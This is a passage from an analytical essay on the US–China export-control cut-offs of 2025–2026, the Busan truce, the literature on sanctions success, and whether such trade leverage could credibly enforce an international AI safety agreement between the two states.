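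By then the two governments had made a truce and were arguing over whether it had been broken. In Geneva in May, the United States agreed to cut its new tariff from 125% to 10% for 90 days and expected China to ease the rare earth controls. When supplies remained scarce, Trump publicly accused China of violating the deal. China accused the United States of undermining it with several new measures, including guidance against using Huawei's AI chips.

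Liu's CNN article *US lifts chip design software curbs against China following London trade talks* reports that the United States retaliated in late May by cutting off Chinese buyers from chip design software. The United States also restricted exports of jet engines and ethane, a raw material for plastics. China was buying just under half of American ethane exports, so American producers shared the cost. At talks in London in June, China agreed to speed up rare earth approvals and the United States agreed to lift its restrictions. By early July, all three leading software suppliers had confirmed they could sell to China again.

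This episode is the closest in these two years to what an AI agreement would require. Washington believed that Beijing had broken a promise, withheld goods at several American-controlled chokepoints within about three weeks, and lifted the restrictions after Beijing renewed its promise. The cut-off was credible and had some effect. But the April licensing rule stayed in place, and Natalucci and Rebucci note that American manufacturers still faced disruptions afterwards. The suspected breach was also much easier to detect than a secret training run, because carmakers knew at once that their magnets had not arrived. And China could remedy the breach by approving shipments. A government that had trained a forbidden model could promise to delete it, but nobody could be sure that it hadn't kept a copy.

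### Autumn 2025 and the Busan truce

In August the United States approved some Nvidia and AMD chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue, and the two governments extended the tariff truce to 10 November. The next round began on 29 September with the American affiliates rule, which covered foreign companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, including Nexperia. According to Natalucci and Rebucci, the rule closed a loophole that had let companies such as Huawei obtain American technology through unlisted subsidiaries.

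On 9 October, China issued six notices with its broadest export controls yet. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025), reported that a ministry spokesman had presented them partly as a response to the affiliates rule. The notices put five more rare earths under control. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), would also have required foreign exporters to get Chinese approval for goods, including foreign-made chips and AI-related devices, that contained even trace amounts of certain Chinese rare earths. The American foreign direct product rule similarly applies to some goods made abroad.

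Trump answered the next day by threatening an additional 100% tariff and export controls on critical software from 1 November. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to pull back.

The White House's fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists the terms of the deal. China would suspend the October controls, drop its retaliatory tariffs, act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, let the chipmaker Nexperia's Chinese plants resume exports, and buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year. The United States would suspend the affiliates rule for a year, cut its tariffs by ten percentage points, and put off its measures against Chinese shipping. The list includes no AI safety commitment by either side.

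On 7 November, China suspended the October notices for a year, according to Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on Oct. 9* (2025). Two days later, it suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, Xinhua reported in *China suspends part of control measures on dual-use items export to US* (2025).

The two governments described the bargain somewhat differently. The White House said that China would issue general licences for rare earths and other minerals, which would amount to the "de facto removal" of every control imposed since 2023. Global Rift notes that China's notices suspended specific measures and left the April licensing in place. An AI agreement with the same ambiguity would be hard to enforce, because each side could withhold supplies while sincerely believing that the other had broken the agreement.

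### A truce renewed two months at a time

In the months after the Busan truce, American officials dropped planned sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American telecom companies that Washington attributes to China. Natalucci and Rebucci treat this as a sign of détente. It is also a case where a government blamed another for a serious security violation but withheld the penalty it had planned while it had a trade truce to protect.

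On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. Washington could have asked for inspections or a limit on training in return, but it asked for money instead, so the deal did not show Beijing that chip supply depended on how China developed AI.

The truce did not stop smaller cut-offs. On 22 June 2026, China put ten American companies on its export control list after the Pentagon labelled leading Chinese technology firms as linked to the military, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026). The ten included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which the United States relies on to build its own rare earth supply. The order barred anyone in any country from transferring Chinese goods with both civilian and military uses to the ten companies. China also excluded 46 American firms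 from government procurement. These measures affected named companies, whereas the October 2025 controls could have disrupted whole industries.

The suspensions agreed after Busan were due to expire in November 2026. On 9 November, China extended its pause on the October controls to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The United States did the same for the affiliates rule (Commerce Department, Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Both governments also extended pauses on other measures, including those affecting shipping (Ma, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, 2026).

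The truce therefore includes something like a snapback, since the suspended controls return on a fixed date unless the governments renew the pause. But both sides renewed it as soon as the date came near. An AI agreement could instead tie the snapback to a finding by inspectors, but the parties would still be tempted to stop it whenever it threatened to hurt them.

A week after these extensions, the United States tightened its controls on AI chips. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that the rule of 16 November requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, because buyers there might divert them to China. The rule exempts American companies with data centres in those countries, which limits its cost to the United States. Overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to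 Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. A 100-day training run that began when the rule came out would be nearly finished by then, so a rule to enforce AI safety commitments would need a much shorter deadline.

Data centres that serve Chinese customers must also identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report. That would give Washington information it could use in an AI agreement. Reports differ slightly on when the rule took effect. The Associated Press says it was at once, while EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the date as 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

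The rule followed a dispute within the US government over Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company with tens of thousands of Nvidia processors unaccounted for. Bessent said that four agencies had wanted to blacklist the company but that the Commerce Department, which was in charge, had not. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added that he understood both sides. The Commerce and Justice departments said instead that Commerce had opened an investigation in 2024 and carried out site checks with the Singaporean police, before the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal case. Megaspeed says that it obeys the law. Trump's remark doesn't prove that trade diplomacy delayed the penalty, but it suggests that an American president would find it reasonable to leave a suspected violation unpunished to protect relations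 with China.

China's Commerce Ministry first responded by warning that it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). American officials were already preparing for a response, Hindustan Times reported in *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Two days later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to maintain the truce but reached no agreement on advanced chips or rare earths, according to BigGo Finance. On 24 November, a week after its warning, the ministry extended the suspension of the gallium and germanium ban to late January, Xinhua reported.

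### How long the cut-offs lasted

The main cut-offs of the period differ a great deal in how long they stayed in force.

| Cut-off | Began | Lifted or suspended | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese ban on gallium and germanium for the United States | December 2024 | 9 November 2025 | 11 months |
| Chinese licensing of seven rare earths | 4 April 2025 | Still in force | 20 months so far |
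| American curbs on design software, ethane and jet engines | Late May 2025 | By early July 2025 | About 5 weeks |
| American affiliates rule | 29 September 2025 | 10 November 2025 | 6 weeks |
| Chinese rare earth controls of October 2025 | 9 October 2025 | 7 November 2025 | 4 weeks |

In the earlier example of an AI pact linked to trade, cheating stays worthwhile unless the cheater loses both forms of cooperation for about three years. Three of these five cut-offs lasted six weeks or less. A target that lost 7 over a full year would lose only about 0.8 in six weeks. The rare earth licensing has lasted longest, probably because China could ease it without repealing it, but that flexibility also makes it an unsteady penalty.

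A cut-off can be short and still succeed, since a penalty should end once the target complies. The American curbs of May 2025 ended roughly that way. In the autumn, though, each government pulled back because the other did. China's October controls helped get an American restriction suspended in about a month. A state caught breaking an AI agreement would want to get its own penalty suspended by imposing similar controls, and this precedent would encourage it to try.

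### Stable deterrence or bargaining counters?

Natalucci and Rebucci interpret the contest as *economic mutually assured destruction*, by analogy with the nuclear balance. Each side can seriously disrupt the other's economy, so neither uses its full power. Natalucci and Rebucci expect several years of "unstable stability", with repeated flare-ups that end in de-escalation.

Natalucci and Rebucci test this view against the alternative that only the United States has power over supply chains. If that were so, Washington would escalate, Beijing would give way or retaliate only symbolically, and companies would worry only about American restrictions. If deterrence is mutual, both sides should retaliate effectively, both should stand down while keeping their legal powers, and companies should worry about Chinese controls too. The events of 2025 fit mutual deterrence better. Natalucci and Rebucci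 also counted how often companies mentioned each country's restrictions in calls with investors. American measures dominated from 2019 until late 2024, but by the end of 2025 the gap had narrowed to less than ten percentage points.

This is good evidence that American dominance is no longer one-sided, but weaker evidence of stability. Natalucci and Rebucci already knew how the 2025 conflict had ended when they set out their theory's predictions, and mentions in investor calls measure attention rather than damage. The nuclear comparison also has limits, because a government can withhold a few goods for a few weeks and then restore supply, which makes economic weapons much easier to use than nuclear ones. Both governments used them, and kept taking smaller measures during the truce. Natalucci and Rebucci expect such low-level conflict, and add that the balance could break down if either side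 stopped depending on the other.

Mutual deterrence, even if it is stable, deters the cut-off itself. Washington and Beijing avoid a complete break in trade because both would suffer, and they would have the same reason to avoid one after one discovered the other's forbidden training run. Stable deterrence could therefore protect a cheater from punishment. But it would help an AI agreement by making either side less likely to invent a violation as a pretext for a cut-off it already wanted.

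The other interpretation is that both governments have turned their chokepoints into bargaining chips. At Busan they exchanged rare earths and export rules for soybeans, tariff cuts, port fees and action on fentanyl. AsiaOne notes that Trump has a history of threatening or imposing technology restrictions on China before high-level meetings, and Chinese experts quoted by Ma urged Washington to stop using new restrictions as leverage. If Beijing regards every American restriction as a bargaining move, it will treat a penalty for breaking an AI agreement the same way and ask what Washington wants for removing it. A rich state may then decide that a powerful model is worth the concessions.

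Defenders of linkage could fairly reply that this bargaining shows both governments can keep a conditional exchange going. Each suspended its controls because the other did, and they renewed the suspensions on the same day. An AI agreement would need the same kind of exchange, but the governments would be trading supplies for a promise about what happens inside a data centre, which is much harder to check than the Busan conditions were. A suspended regulation is a public document, and a buyer knows whether its magnets have arrived.

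On the evidence so far, the bargaining interpretation better predicts how these two governments would treat a safety penalty. They impose cut-offs quickly and answer them forcefully, so the threat of some punishment is credible. But they have been much less willing to keep a costly cut-off in place for years, and they have traded controls away for unrelated concessions.

But the demands in 2025 and 2026 concerned trade and access to technology, not AI safety commitments, and a president may give up a tariff far more readily than the country's security. In the payoff example, Washington would accept a counter-cut if it valued punishment at more than 6, and clear evidence of a project that threatened millions of lives could easily raise the value above that. The record is more informative about lesser or disputed violations, such as a gap in the chip count or an accident that one side failed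 to report. Those look more like Salt Typhoon, over which Washington planned sanctions but did not impose them.

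## How the leverage fades

Each cut-off of 2025 and 2026 gave its target a reason to reduce its dependence on the supplier. Even a threat that nobody carries out has this effect, because a government that expects a cut-off will prepare for it. Both sides are therefore trying to reduce the mutual dependence that would enforce an agreement.

### Why targets build their own supply

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1945 that a country's dependence on a trading partner is determined by how well it could replace that partner, both as a buyer and as a seller. Bhattathiripad and Veetil count Hirschman as their closest predecessor. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models what countries do once they understand their dependence. In the first of the model's three stages, governments set policies for their own industries, for example by subsidising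 a domestic supplier. In the second, one dominant country, the hegemon, threatens to cut foreign firms off from its goods unless they make concessions. In the third, everyone produces and trades. Anyone who wants a substitute has to build it in the first stage, because it is too late once the hegemon makes its threat.

Let V be what a firm earns with the hegemon's goods and V₀ what it earns without them. The most that the hegemon can demand is

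V − V₀

which leaves the firm with V₀. The hegemon therefore wants V₀ to be low, while the firm's own government wants it to be high, even at some cost to V.

Suppose a country earns 10 a year with a foreign supplier's goods and would earn only 3 without them. The supplier can demand 7, leaving the country with 3. If the country builds its own industry and buys only from it, it earns 5 after costs. It therefore builds, and the supplier gets nothing. Total income falls from 10 to 5. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off this way, and all of them end up worse off than if coercion had been impossible.

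Each country that withdraws can also give the rest another reason to leave. A payment system, for example, becomes less useful as banks leave it. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". They regard complete separation as an extreme case, and their model has only one country that can make threats. With two such countries, each would have reason to keep the other dependent on it while reducing its own dependence.

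Leverage can fall much faster than market share. Clayton and colleagues calculate it from the share of spending that goes to the hegemon and from how easily buyers can switch. In the standard form of that calculation, losing a supplier with a share ω of a buyer's spending multiplies the cost of the input by

(1 − ω)^(−1/(σ − 1))

where σ measures how easily one supplier's goods replace another's. If σ is 3, losing a supplier with 95% of the market multiplies the cost by 4.5. At 85% the figure is 2.6, and at 50% it is 1.4. A new source with a tenth of the market would thus remove more than half of the cost increase. The formula assumes that the new source can expand, however, so a sudden cut-off would hurt more if the only other refinery was already running at full capacity.

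Fishman (2026) argues in *How to Fight an Economic War* that the United States needs only enough non-Chinese rare earths to break China's monopoly, provided that production can grow in a crisis. China has done something similar in finance. After the United States sanctioned Russia over Crimea in 2014, China launched its own payment system, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions. The system is far smaller than SWIFT, and Fishman considers it an insurance policy.

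### The trade that states expect

In *Economic Interdependence and War*, the political scientist Dale Copeland argues that present trade is a poor guide to whether states will keep the peace. His main variable is "a state's expectations of the future trade and investment environment", as quoted in a roundtable on the book at H-Diplo, a forum for diplomatic historians. A state that expects trade to continue has something to lose by fighting, but one that depends on imports and expects to lose them may decide to act while it still can. In *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, Snyder (2015) summarises Copeland as arguing that it also matters whether a state expects dependence to benefit it or leave it vulnerable.

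Copeland writes about war, but the argument also applies to the repeated game of AI and trade. In the linked example with δ = 0.7, cheating brought 11 and cost 18.7 in future losses, of which 14.0 came from trade and 4.7 from the AI pact. Suppose now that the yearly loss from a trade break shrinks by a quarter each year, as both sides find substitutes. The future loss from trade is then

0.7 × 6 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.75) = 8.8

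in the first year, 6.6 in the second and 5.0 in the third. With the AI pact's 4.7 added, the totals are 13.5, 11.3 and 9.6, so the agreement seems safe for two years and fails in the third.

But both governments can foresee the third year. In the second year, neither expects the AI pact to survive, so a cheater would lose only trade worth 6.6, less than the 11 it would gain. Both sides therefore expect cheating in the second year, which means a cheater in the first year would lose only 8.8, also less than 11. The agreement fails immediately, although current trade has not fallen.

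A government may also want to use its leverage before it disappears. If Beijing expects other countries to produce enough rare earths by the early 2030s, a threat to withhold its own would be more effective in 2027 than in 2032. That gives it a reason to press a doubtful accusation early.

Trade can shrink even if neither government sets out to reduce its dependence. Fan, Wo and Xiang (2026), in *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization*, used a language model to compile 833,485 political events between pairs of countries since 1950, and scored each relationship from hostile to friendly. Among 32 major economies, a lasting improvement of one standard deviation raised trade by about 22% in the long run. Relations between the United States and China worsened by about one standard deviation around the 2018 trade war. If the effect is symmetrical and the damage lasts, their trade would end up about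 18% lower than it would otherwise have been. Sanctions explained less than a fifth of the effect of relations on trade, and tariffs explained very little. These figures are averages for all goods, and a carmaker with no other source of magnets will keep buying them even from a country on bad terms with its own.

### What China has built and what it has planned

Foreign companies still have about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. But over the seven quarters after mid-2024, sales in China by the five largest foreign suppliers shrank by 3% a year, while those by the five largest Chinese suppliers grew by 36% a year. Naura, one of those five Chinese suppliers, overtook Tokyo Electron and the American firm KLA in late 2025 to become the third-largest supplier in China of equipment other than lithography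 machines.

Lithography is further behind. SMIC has been testing an immersion machine designed for 28-nanometre chips to see whether repeated exposures can produce 7-nanometre ones, according to the American Enterprise Institute report by Fedasiuk and Torres. That is still far from running many such machines in continuous production. In the meantime, Chinese firms can use the Dutch machines they already have, including about 90 immersion machines probably bought in 2024 alone.

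China's progress in memory is easier to confirm because many of the products are already on sale. CXMT's share of the world's capacity for ordinary working memory has risen from 10% to over 16% since 2024, and another Chinese company, YMTC, had 13% of the flash storage market in early 2026. In high-bandwidth memory, CXMT mainly has a target of starting mass production of the HBM3 generation in 2026, and Rhodium Group considers its ability to do so unproven.

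Forecasts for AI chips need similar care. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 chips in 2025 and aimed for 1.6 million in 2026. Rhodium Group calculates that SMIC could make 1.2 million chips for Huawei in 2027 if yields were poor and a quarter of its advanced capacity went to them. With half of that capacity and a 50% yield, it could make more than six million. The higher estimate rests on optimistic assumptions, and the chips would still need memory.

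### Rare earths and Pax Silica

Despite announcements of new rare earth sources elsewhere, China accounted for about 90% of the growth in global supply after 2020. Production therefore became more concentrated while other governments were trying to spread it out. Mines outside China take about eight years to develop, according to an International Energy Agency estimate that Rhodium Group cites. Bessent has said that the United States can break China's hold in two years, which would require existing mines and refineries to expand very quickly.

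In May 2025 the Australian company Lynas made dysprosium oxide at its Malaysian refinery, the first commercial output of a separated heavy rare earth outside China. Magnet production outside China is at an earlier stage. Under a July 2025 agreement with the US Defense Department, the American company MP Materials plans to start up a second magnet factory in 2028, which would raise its total capacity to 10,000 tonnes a year. China makes more than 200,000 tonnes a year. The planned factory could supply magnets for a lot of missiles, but it could not replace Chinese magnets in the car industry.

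These projects also need customers willing to pay more than the Chinese price. Chinese manufacturers buy over half of the rare earths that go into magnets, so a refinery elsewhere starts out far from its main market. The Defense Department has guaranteed MP Materials a minimum price for ten years. Rhodium Group suggests similar guarantees for germanium, with the companies building AI data centres as large buyers, since their fibre-optic cables need it.

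Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries concerned with AI supply chains, is meant to coordinate such efforts. It had 24 members by June 2026, according to The Sentinel's *US-Led PaxSilica Alliance Expands to 24 Countries, Strengthens Global AI Cooperation* (2026). In November the United States, India and eight other members signed a declaration that makes protecting these supply chains a shared task (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions. A $250 million fund is still a proposal, and Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes open questions about who will pay for it. By comparison, China's latest national chip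 fund has $47.5 billion. Pax Silica has held meetings and made plans, but it is not yet known to have increased physical supply.

Fishman argues that America's main chokepoints will be much harder to overcome than China's, because other countries are technically able to refine rare earths, though doing so is dirty and expensive. That seems right for lithography but less convincing for memory, since CXMT already makes ordinary memory chips in quantity.

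### How fast could the leverage fade?

Gan's pause game gives a way to put a number on this. The earlier extension of the game assumed that a cheater caught in time loses trade worth L, and that L stays the same throughout the pause. Suppose instead that L starts at 1 and halves every H months:

L(t) = (1/2)^(t/H)

How long must the half-life H be for the pause to last 24 months? By then the response window has shrunk to 5.74 months, and neither country will pay for a monitoring rate above 0.0556 a month. The two multiply to 0.319. With Gan's payoffs, cheating doesn't pay if

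ln[(2.2 + L)/(1.5 + L)] ≤ 0.319

Taking the exponential of both sides gives

(2.2 + L)/(1.5 + L) ≤ 1.376

which requires L to be at least 0.364. A loss that starts at 1 is still that large after 24 months if

H ≥ 24 × ln 2 / ln(1/0.364) ≈ 16.5 months

The next table repeats the calculation for other half-lives, with dates interpolated from Gan's catch-up times.

| Half-life of the trade loss | Last month in which the pause holds |
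|---|---|
| No trade penalty | 18.9 |
| 6 months | About 20½ |
| 12 months | About 23 |
| 16.5 months | 24 |
| 24 months | About 25½ |
| 36 months | About 27 |
| No fading | About 30½ |

Even a half-life of three years removes about a third of the extra time that a constant penalty would add. The requirement is also somewhat lenient, because a government that starts cheating in month 24 may not lose any trade until inspectors catch it. If they catch it at the end of the response window, almost six months later, the half-life has to be about 20 months.

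All these inputs are illustrative, and a starting loss of 1 is very large. Fishman cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that if the United States lost 30% of its supply of neodymium, a rare earth used in magnets, this would reduce its GDP by 2.2%. If 1 stands for a whole economy, that is a loss of about 0.02. For the pause to last to month 24, the penalty must start at 0.364 or higher, even if it never fades.

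Actual replacement rates vary widely. If Chinese and foreign equipment makers kept growing and shrinking at their recent rates, the foreign share of the Chinese market would take almost five years to fall by half. By the cost formula above, with σ at 3, the harm from losing foreign equipment would halve in about two and a half years, still longer than 16.5 months. Foreign high-bandwidth memory could be replaced faster. Epoch AI's forecast for usable memory implies that Nvidia's lead over Huawei halves about every nine months. Neither figure measures L directly, but they suggest that an agreement should rely more on equipment and servicing than on memory.

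An agreement that starts late may also come after both sides have replaced today's chokepoints. In the *Plan A* scenario, as Gan describes it, the two governments reach their agreement in 2029 but don't pause frontier development until 2035, which would give both sides years to replace them before the pause.

### Could the two sides agree to stay dependent?

In the example of the country that earned 10 with foreign goods and 5 from its own industry, the supplier lost everything because it couldn't promise to limit its demands. If it could bind itself to demand no more than 4, the country would keep 6 and have no reason to build its own industry. Clayton and colleagues prove a similar result in their model, where a hegemon gains by limiting its own threats because other countries then remain in its network.

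An AI agreement could include such a limit by guaranteeing supply to any party that inspectors had not found in violation. The guarantee would have to bind the supplier's own leaders. Fishman proposes that Congress require its approval for sanctions on more sectors, and a similar law could protect agreed exports to China. Beijing would find it harder to offer an equivalent guarantee, since no Chinese legislature or court would stop the leadership from breaking it. The American guarantee would also be worth little if it excluded the goods China most wants, such as extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

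The parties could go further and limit their substitutes. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a partial precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict their missile defences so that each stayed exposed to the other's retaliation, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A supply chain version might cap American magnet production and Chinese production of high-bandwidth memory. Factories are easier to find than secret training runs, so verification would be relatively simple. But the Pentagon would hardly agree to rely on China for missile parts during a crisis over Taiwan, and countries outside the treaty, such as Australia or South Korea, could still build new plants.

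Limits of this kind could be set as quantities. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) proposes that countries agree on how much of a group of goods each should make for itself. Every import would need a certificate, every export would create one, and the government would auction a fixed number more. If a country consumes 100 units and its government auctions 30 certificates, imports can exceed exports by at most 30, so the country has to produce at least 70. As long as certificates remain scarce, it also produces no more than 70. A new subsidy for domestic factories then lowers the price of certificates without raising production, unless it is large enough to push that price to zero.

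Kranz's aim of preventing coercion is more compatible than it sounds with an AI agreement's need to keep some coercion possible. In Kranz's model, a rival can extract a concession only if the target would lose more from a trade crisis than the rival would. To prevent extortion by either side, their losses must be equal, but they can still be large. Each side would then have a lot to lose by cheating, although a side that punished the other would lose just as much.

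The scheme depends on accurate trade figures, which smuggling would distort, and it probably conflicts with World Trade Organization rules. Kranz also advises against starting with a small market such as rare earths, where a single producer could hold back output to drive up the price of certificates.

### Selling chips to keep a customer

The American dispute over chip sales to China is partly about whether to keep China dependent on American chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has spoken of getting China "addicted" to them. Fishman sees logic in this if the aim is deterrence, since the seller should then build up the other side's dependence and hold the threat of a cut-off in reserve. A seller that wants to weaken the other side should cut off supplies now. Sales also take orders away from Huawei, which would otherwise use the revenue and experience to improve its own chips.

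The argument against selling chips starts from the fact that they keep working after a cut-off. McGuire's hypothetical three million H200s would raise the computing power China adds in a year from the 880,000 H100-equivalents expected from Huawei to about 3.9 million, more than four times as much. In Gan's model, quadrupling research computing power doubles the pace of research. Gan also examines a follower whose own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace, about double the 13% in the main example. The pause then holds only until month 8 instead of month 18.9, even though this follower learns less from the leader. Adding a trade loss of 1 would extend it to about month 19. So even if the sales created a threat that large, the agreement would last no longer than with neither the sales nor the threat.

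Chip sales might not create much dependence, as the low number of Chinese orders for the H200 suggests. A government that expects to be cut off later can use imported chips while it builds factories to make its own.

The case for selling is stronger for goods and services that stop being useful as soon as the supplier withdraws them. A Chinese company that rents computing power in a foreign data centre depends on the owner every day and keeps no chips when the contract ends. However, it keeps any model it has already trained, so the owner would need to check large jobs before they finished. The American rule of 16 November 2026 restricts this kind of access, which reduces one of the few forms of dependence that wouldn't leave China with a stock of chips.

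## What the record of sanctions shows

Governments have imposed economic sanctions on one another many hundreds of times since 1914. Researchers' estimates of how often the target gave way range from about a third of the time to almost never, even when they study largely the same cases. None of the cases concerned an AI safety commitment, and few involved two states as evenly matched as the United States and China.

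### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known count is by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007), in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*. It covers 174 cases, from the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War to the threat of sanctions against Ecuador after a coup in 2000. Some cases had several goals or phases, which brings the number of observations to 204. Each observation gets two marks from 1 to 4, one for how far the sender achieved its aim and one for how much the sanctions contributed:

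score = result × contribution

A score of 9 or more counts as a success. This requires at least a 3 on both marks, since 2 × 4 is only 8. A 9 means only that the sender achieved part of its aim and that sanctions helped modestly. By this standard, 70 of the 204 observations (34%) were successes.

| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 22 | 43 | 51% |
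| Change of regime, or democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening military potential | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 10 | 33 | 30% |

The size of the demand clearly matters. Asking a government to report an AI accident it had kept quiet about would probably be a modest demand. Asking it to give up a powerful model would be closer to the goal of weakening a state's military potential, a category that includes sanctions against states seeking nuclear weapons. The type of sanction may matter too. Trade restrictions used alone succeeded in 10 of 40 observations and financial restrictions used alone in 19 of 53, though with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

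Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, rechecked an earlier version of these data, which listed 40 successes among 115 cases up to 1990. He accepted only five of the 40, which puts the success rate across all 115 cases at just over 4%. In 18 of the other 35, he found that the direct or indirect use of force had settled the dispute. In eight, he found no evidence that the target had made the concession. Six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were unclear.

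Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Hufbauer and colleagues credit sanctions with contributing to a result alongside other measures, including covert action and armed force. Pape asks what sanctions achieve on their own. He also leaves out trade wars, in which a state wants better terms of trade, and economic warfare, in which it wants to reduce an opponent's military production.

Pape's question is the more relevant one for two nuclear powers, which would want a trade penalty to work without a threat of war behind it. But his definition leaves out one benefit of a chip cut-off, which is slowing a cheater's next training run, because he would class that as economic warfare.

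Pape also doubts that sanctions will work better in the future. Nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners, modern governments are good at finding substitutes, and unpopular rulers can shift the burden onto their opponents. China has responded to chip controls with subsidies for domestic suppliers and appeals to self-reliance, which fits the first two points well.

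### Threats that nobody had to carry out

Almost all the sanctions in both counts were ones that governments imposed. Suppose 100 governments want to break a promise, and the threat of sanctions deters 80 of them. The other 20 break it, and sanctions make four of those back down. A historian who studies only the imposed sanctions will find that they worked in four of 20 cases, or 20%. But the threat and the sanctions together prevented or reversed 84 of the 100 violations.

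If threats deter a share t of would-be violators, and sanctions succeed against a share s of the rest, the policy as a whole stops

t + (1 − t) × s

With t = 0.8 and s = 0.2, this gives 0.84. If threats deterred nobody, the historian would still find a success rate of 20%, but the policy would stop only 20 violations in 100. So the success rate of imposed sanctions is very weak evidence of how well the threat works. A more effective threat can even lower that rate. If a harsher penalty deterred 90 of the 100 governments, the ten left would be the most determined, and sanctions might move only one of them. The measured success rate would fall to 10%, while the number of violations stopped would rise from 84 to 91.

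This is a *selection effect*: the cases that researchers can observe differ systematically from those they can't. The data of Hufbauer and colleagues contain a hint of it. In 11 of their cases the sender only threatened sanctions, and nine of those threats succeeded. Excluding these 11 cases lowers the overall success rate slightly, to 61 of 193, or 32%. But nine out of 11 overstates how often threats succeed, because when a threat fails and the sender carries it out, the case moves into the much larger group of imposed sanctions. The only failed threats left are the two that the sender abandoned, a Western threat against East Germany over the Berlin Wall in 1961 and a Soviet threat against Romania in 1962.

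*Threat and imposition of economic sanctions 1945–2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes TIES, a dataset designed from the start to include threats. Veetil notes that in 567 of its 1,412 cases (40%), the sender threatened sanctions but never imposed them. In Hufbauer's data the share is 6%. The higher figure makes it plausible that a good deal of coercion ends before any trade stops. It doesn't show how much of that coercion works, since a sender may drop a threat because the target gave in or because the threat was a bluff.

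Supporters of sanctions can also use the selection effect to excuse failures, because nobody can observe a violation that didn't happen. The example assumed that all 100 governments wanted to cheat. If 60 of the 80 that kept their promise had never wanted to break it, the threat deterred only 20 of the 40 governments that wanted to cheat. Adding the four that backed down later gives 24 of 40, or 60%. A researcher would see the same 80 compliant governments in both cases.

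Selection can also lower the recorded success rate because some governments impose sanctions mainly to satisfy their own public. An essay in the online journal Cato Unbound gives as examples Ronald Reagan's sanctions after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983 and George H. W. Bush's after the Tiananmen Square killings in 1989. Informed officials expected little change from such measures, and satisfying the public doesn't count as success on the Hufbauer scale.

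For an AI agreement, deterring violations would matter more than reversing them, so a success rate of 34% or even 4% does not rule out a useful threat. The low rates are more relevant to a government that cheats anyway. It knew about the penalty and decided that the model was worth it, so it is more like the determined 20 than the cautious 80, and a cut-off will probably not change its mind.

### Why rivals concede less

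In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Daniel Drezner asked why governments so often impose sanctions on the states least likely to give in. He explained this by *conflict expectations*, the degree to which each side expects further disputes with the other. A target that expects many more disputes worries that conceding now will weaken it in the next one, both materially and in reputation. A friendly target has less reason to worry. The sender is also more willing to punish a rival, since the rival's loss may help it later. As *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (Gurney, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result, hostile relations give a government reasons to impose sanctions regardless of how likely they are to succeed.

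A simplified version of the target's choice shows the logic. Let L be the loss from sanctions, D the value of what the sender demands, f the chance of another serious dispute, and k what the target would lose in that dispute by having given in now. The target concedes if

L > D + f × k

Suppose that sanctions cost the target 7, the demand is worth 5 to it, and k is 4. A friendly state that sees a 10% chance of another dispute concedes, because 7 is more than 5 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.4. A rival that sees an 80% chance refuses the same demand under the same sanctions, because 7 is less than 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 8.2.

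Hufbauer and colleagues' figures fit this pattern. Sanctions succeeded 46% of the time when earlier relations had been cordial, 33% when they had been neutral and 19% when they had been antagonistic. Even modest demands succeeded only 13% of the time against antagonists. Friends also tend to trade more and receive more aid, so they have more to lose, but the link between earlier relations and success holds in regressions that control for other influences. The links between success and several other factors the researchers thought important do not hold in those regressions.

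Even the 19% overstates how often sanctions work without military force. It comes from nine successes in just under 50 attempts, and in seven of those successes the sender used or threatened force. The other two give a success rate of about 4%, which happens to match Pape's overall rate.

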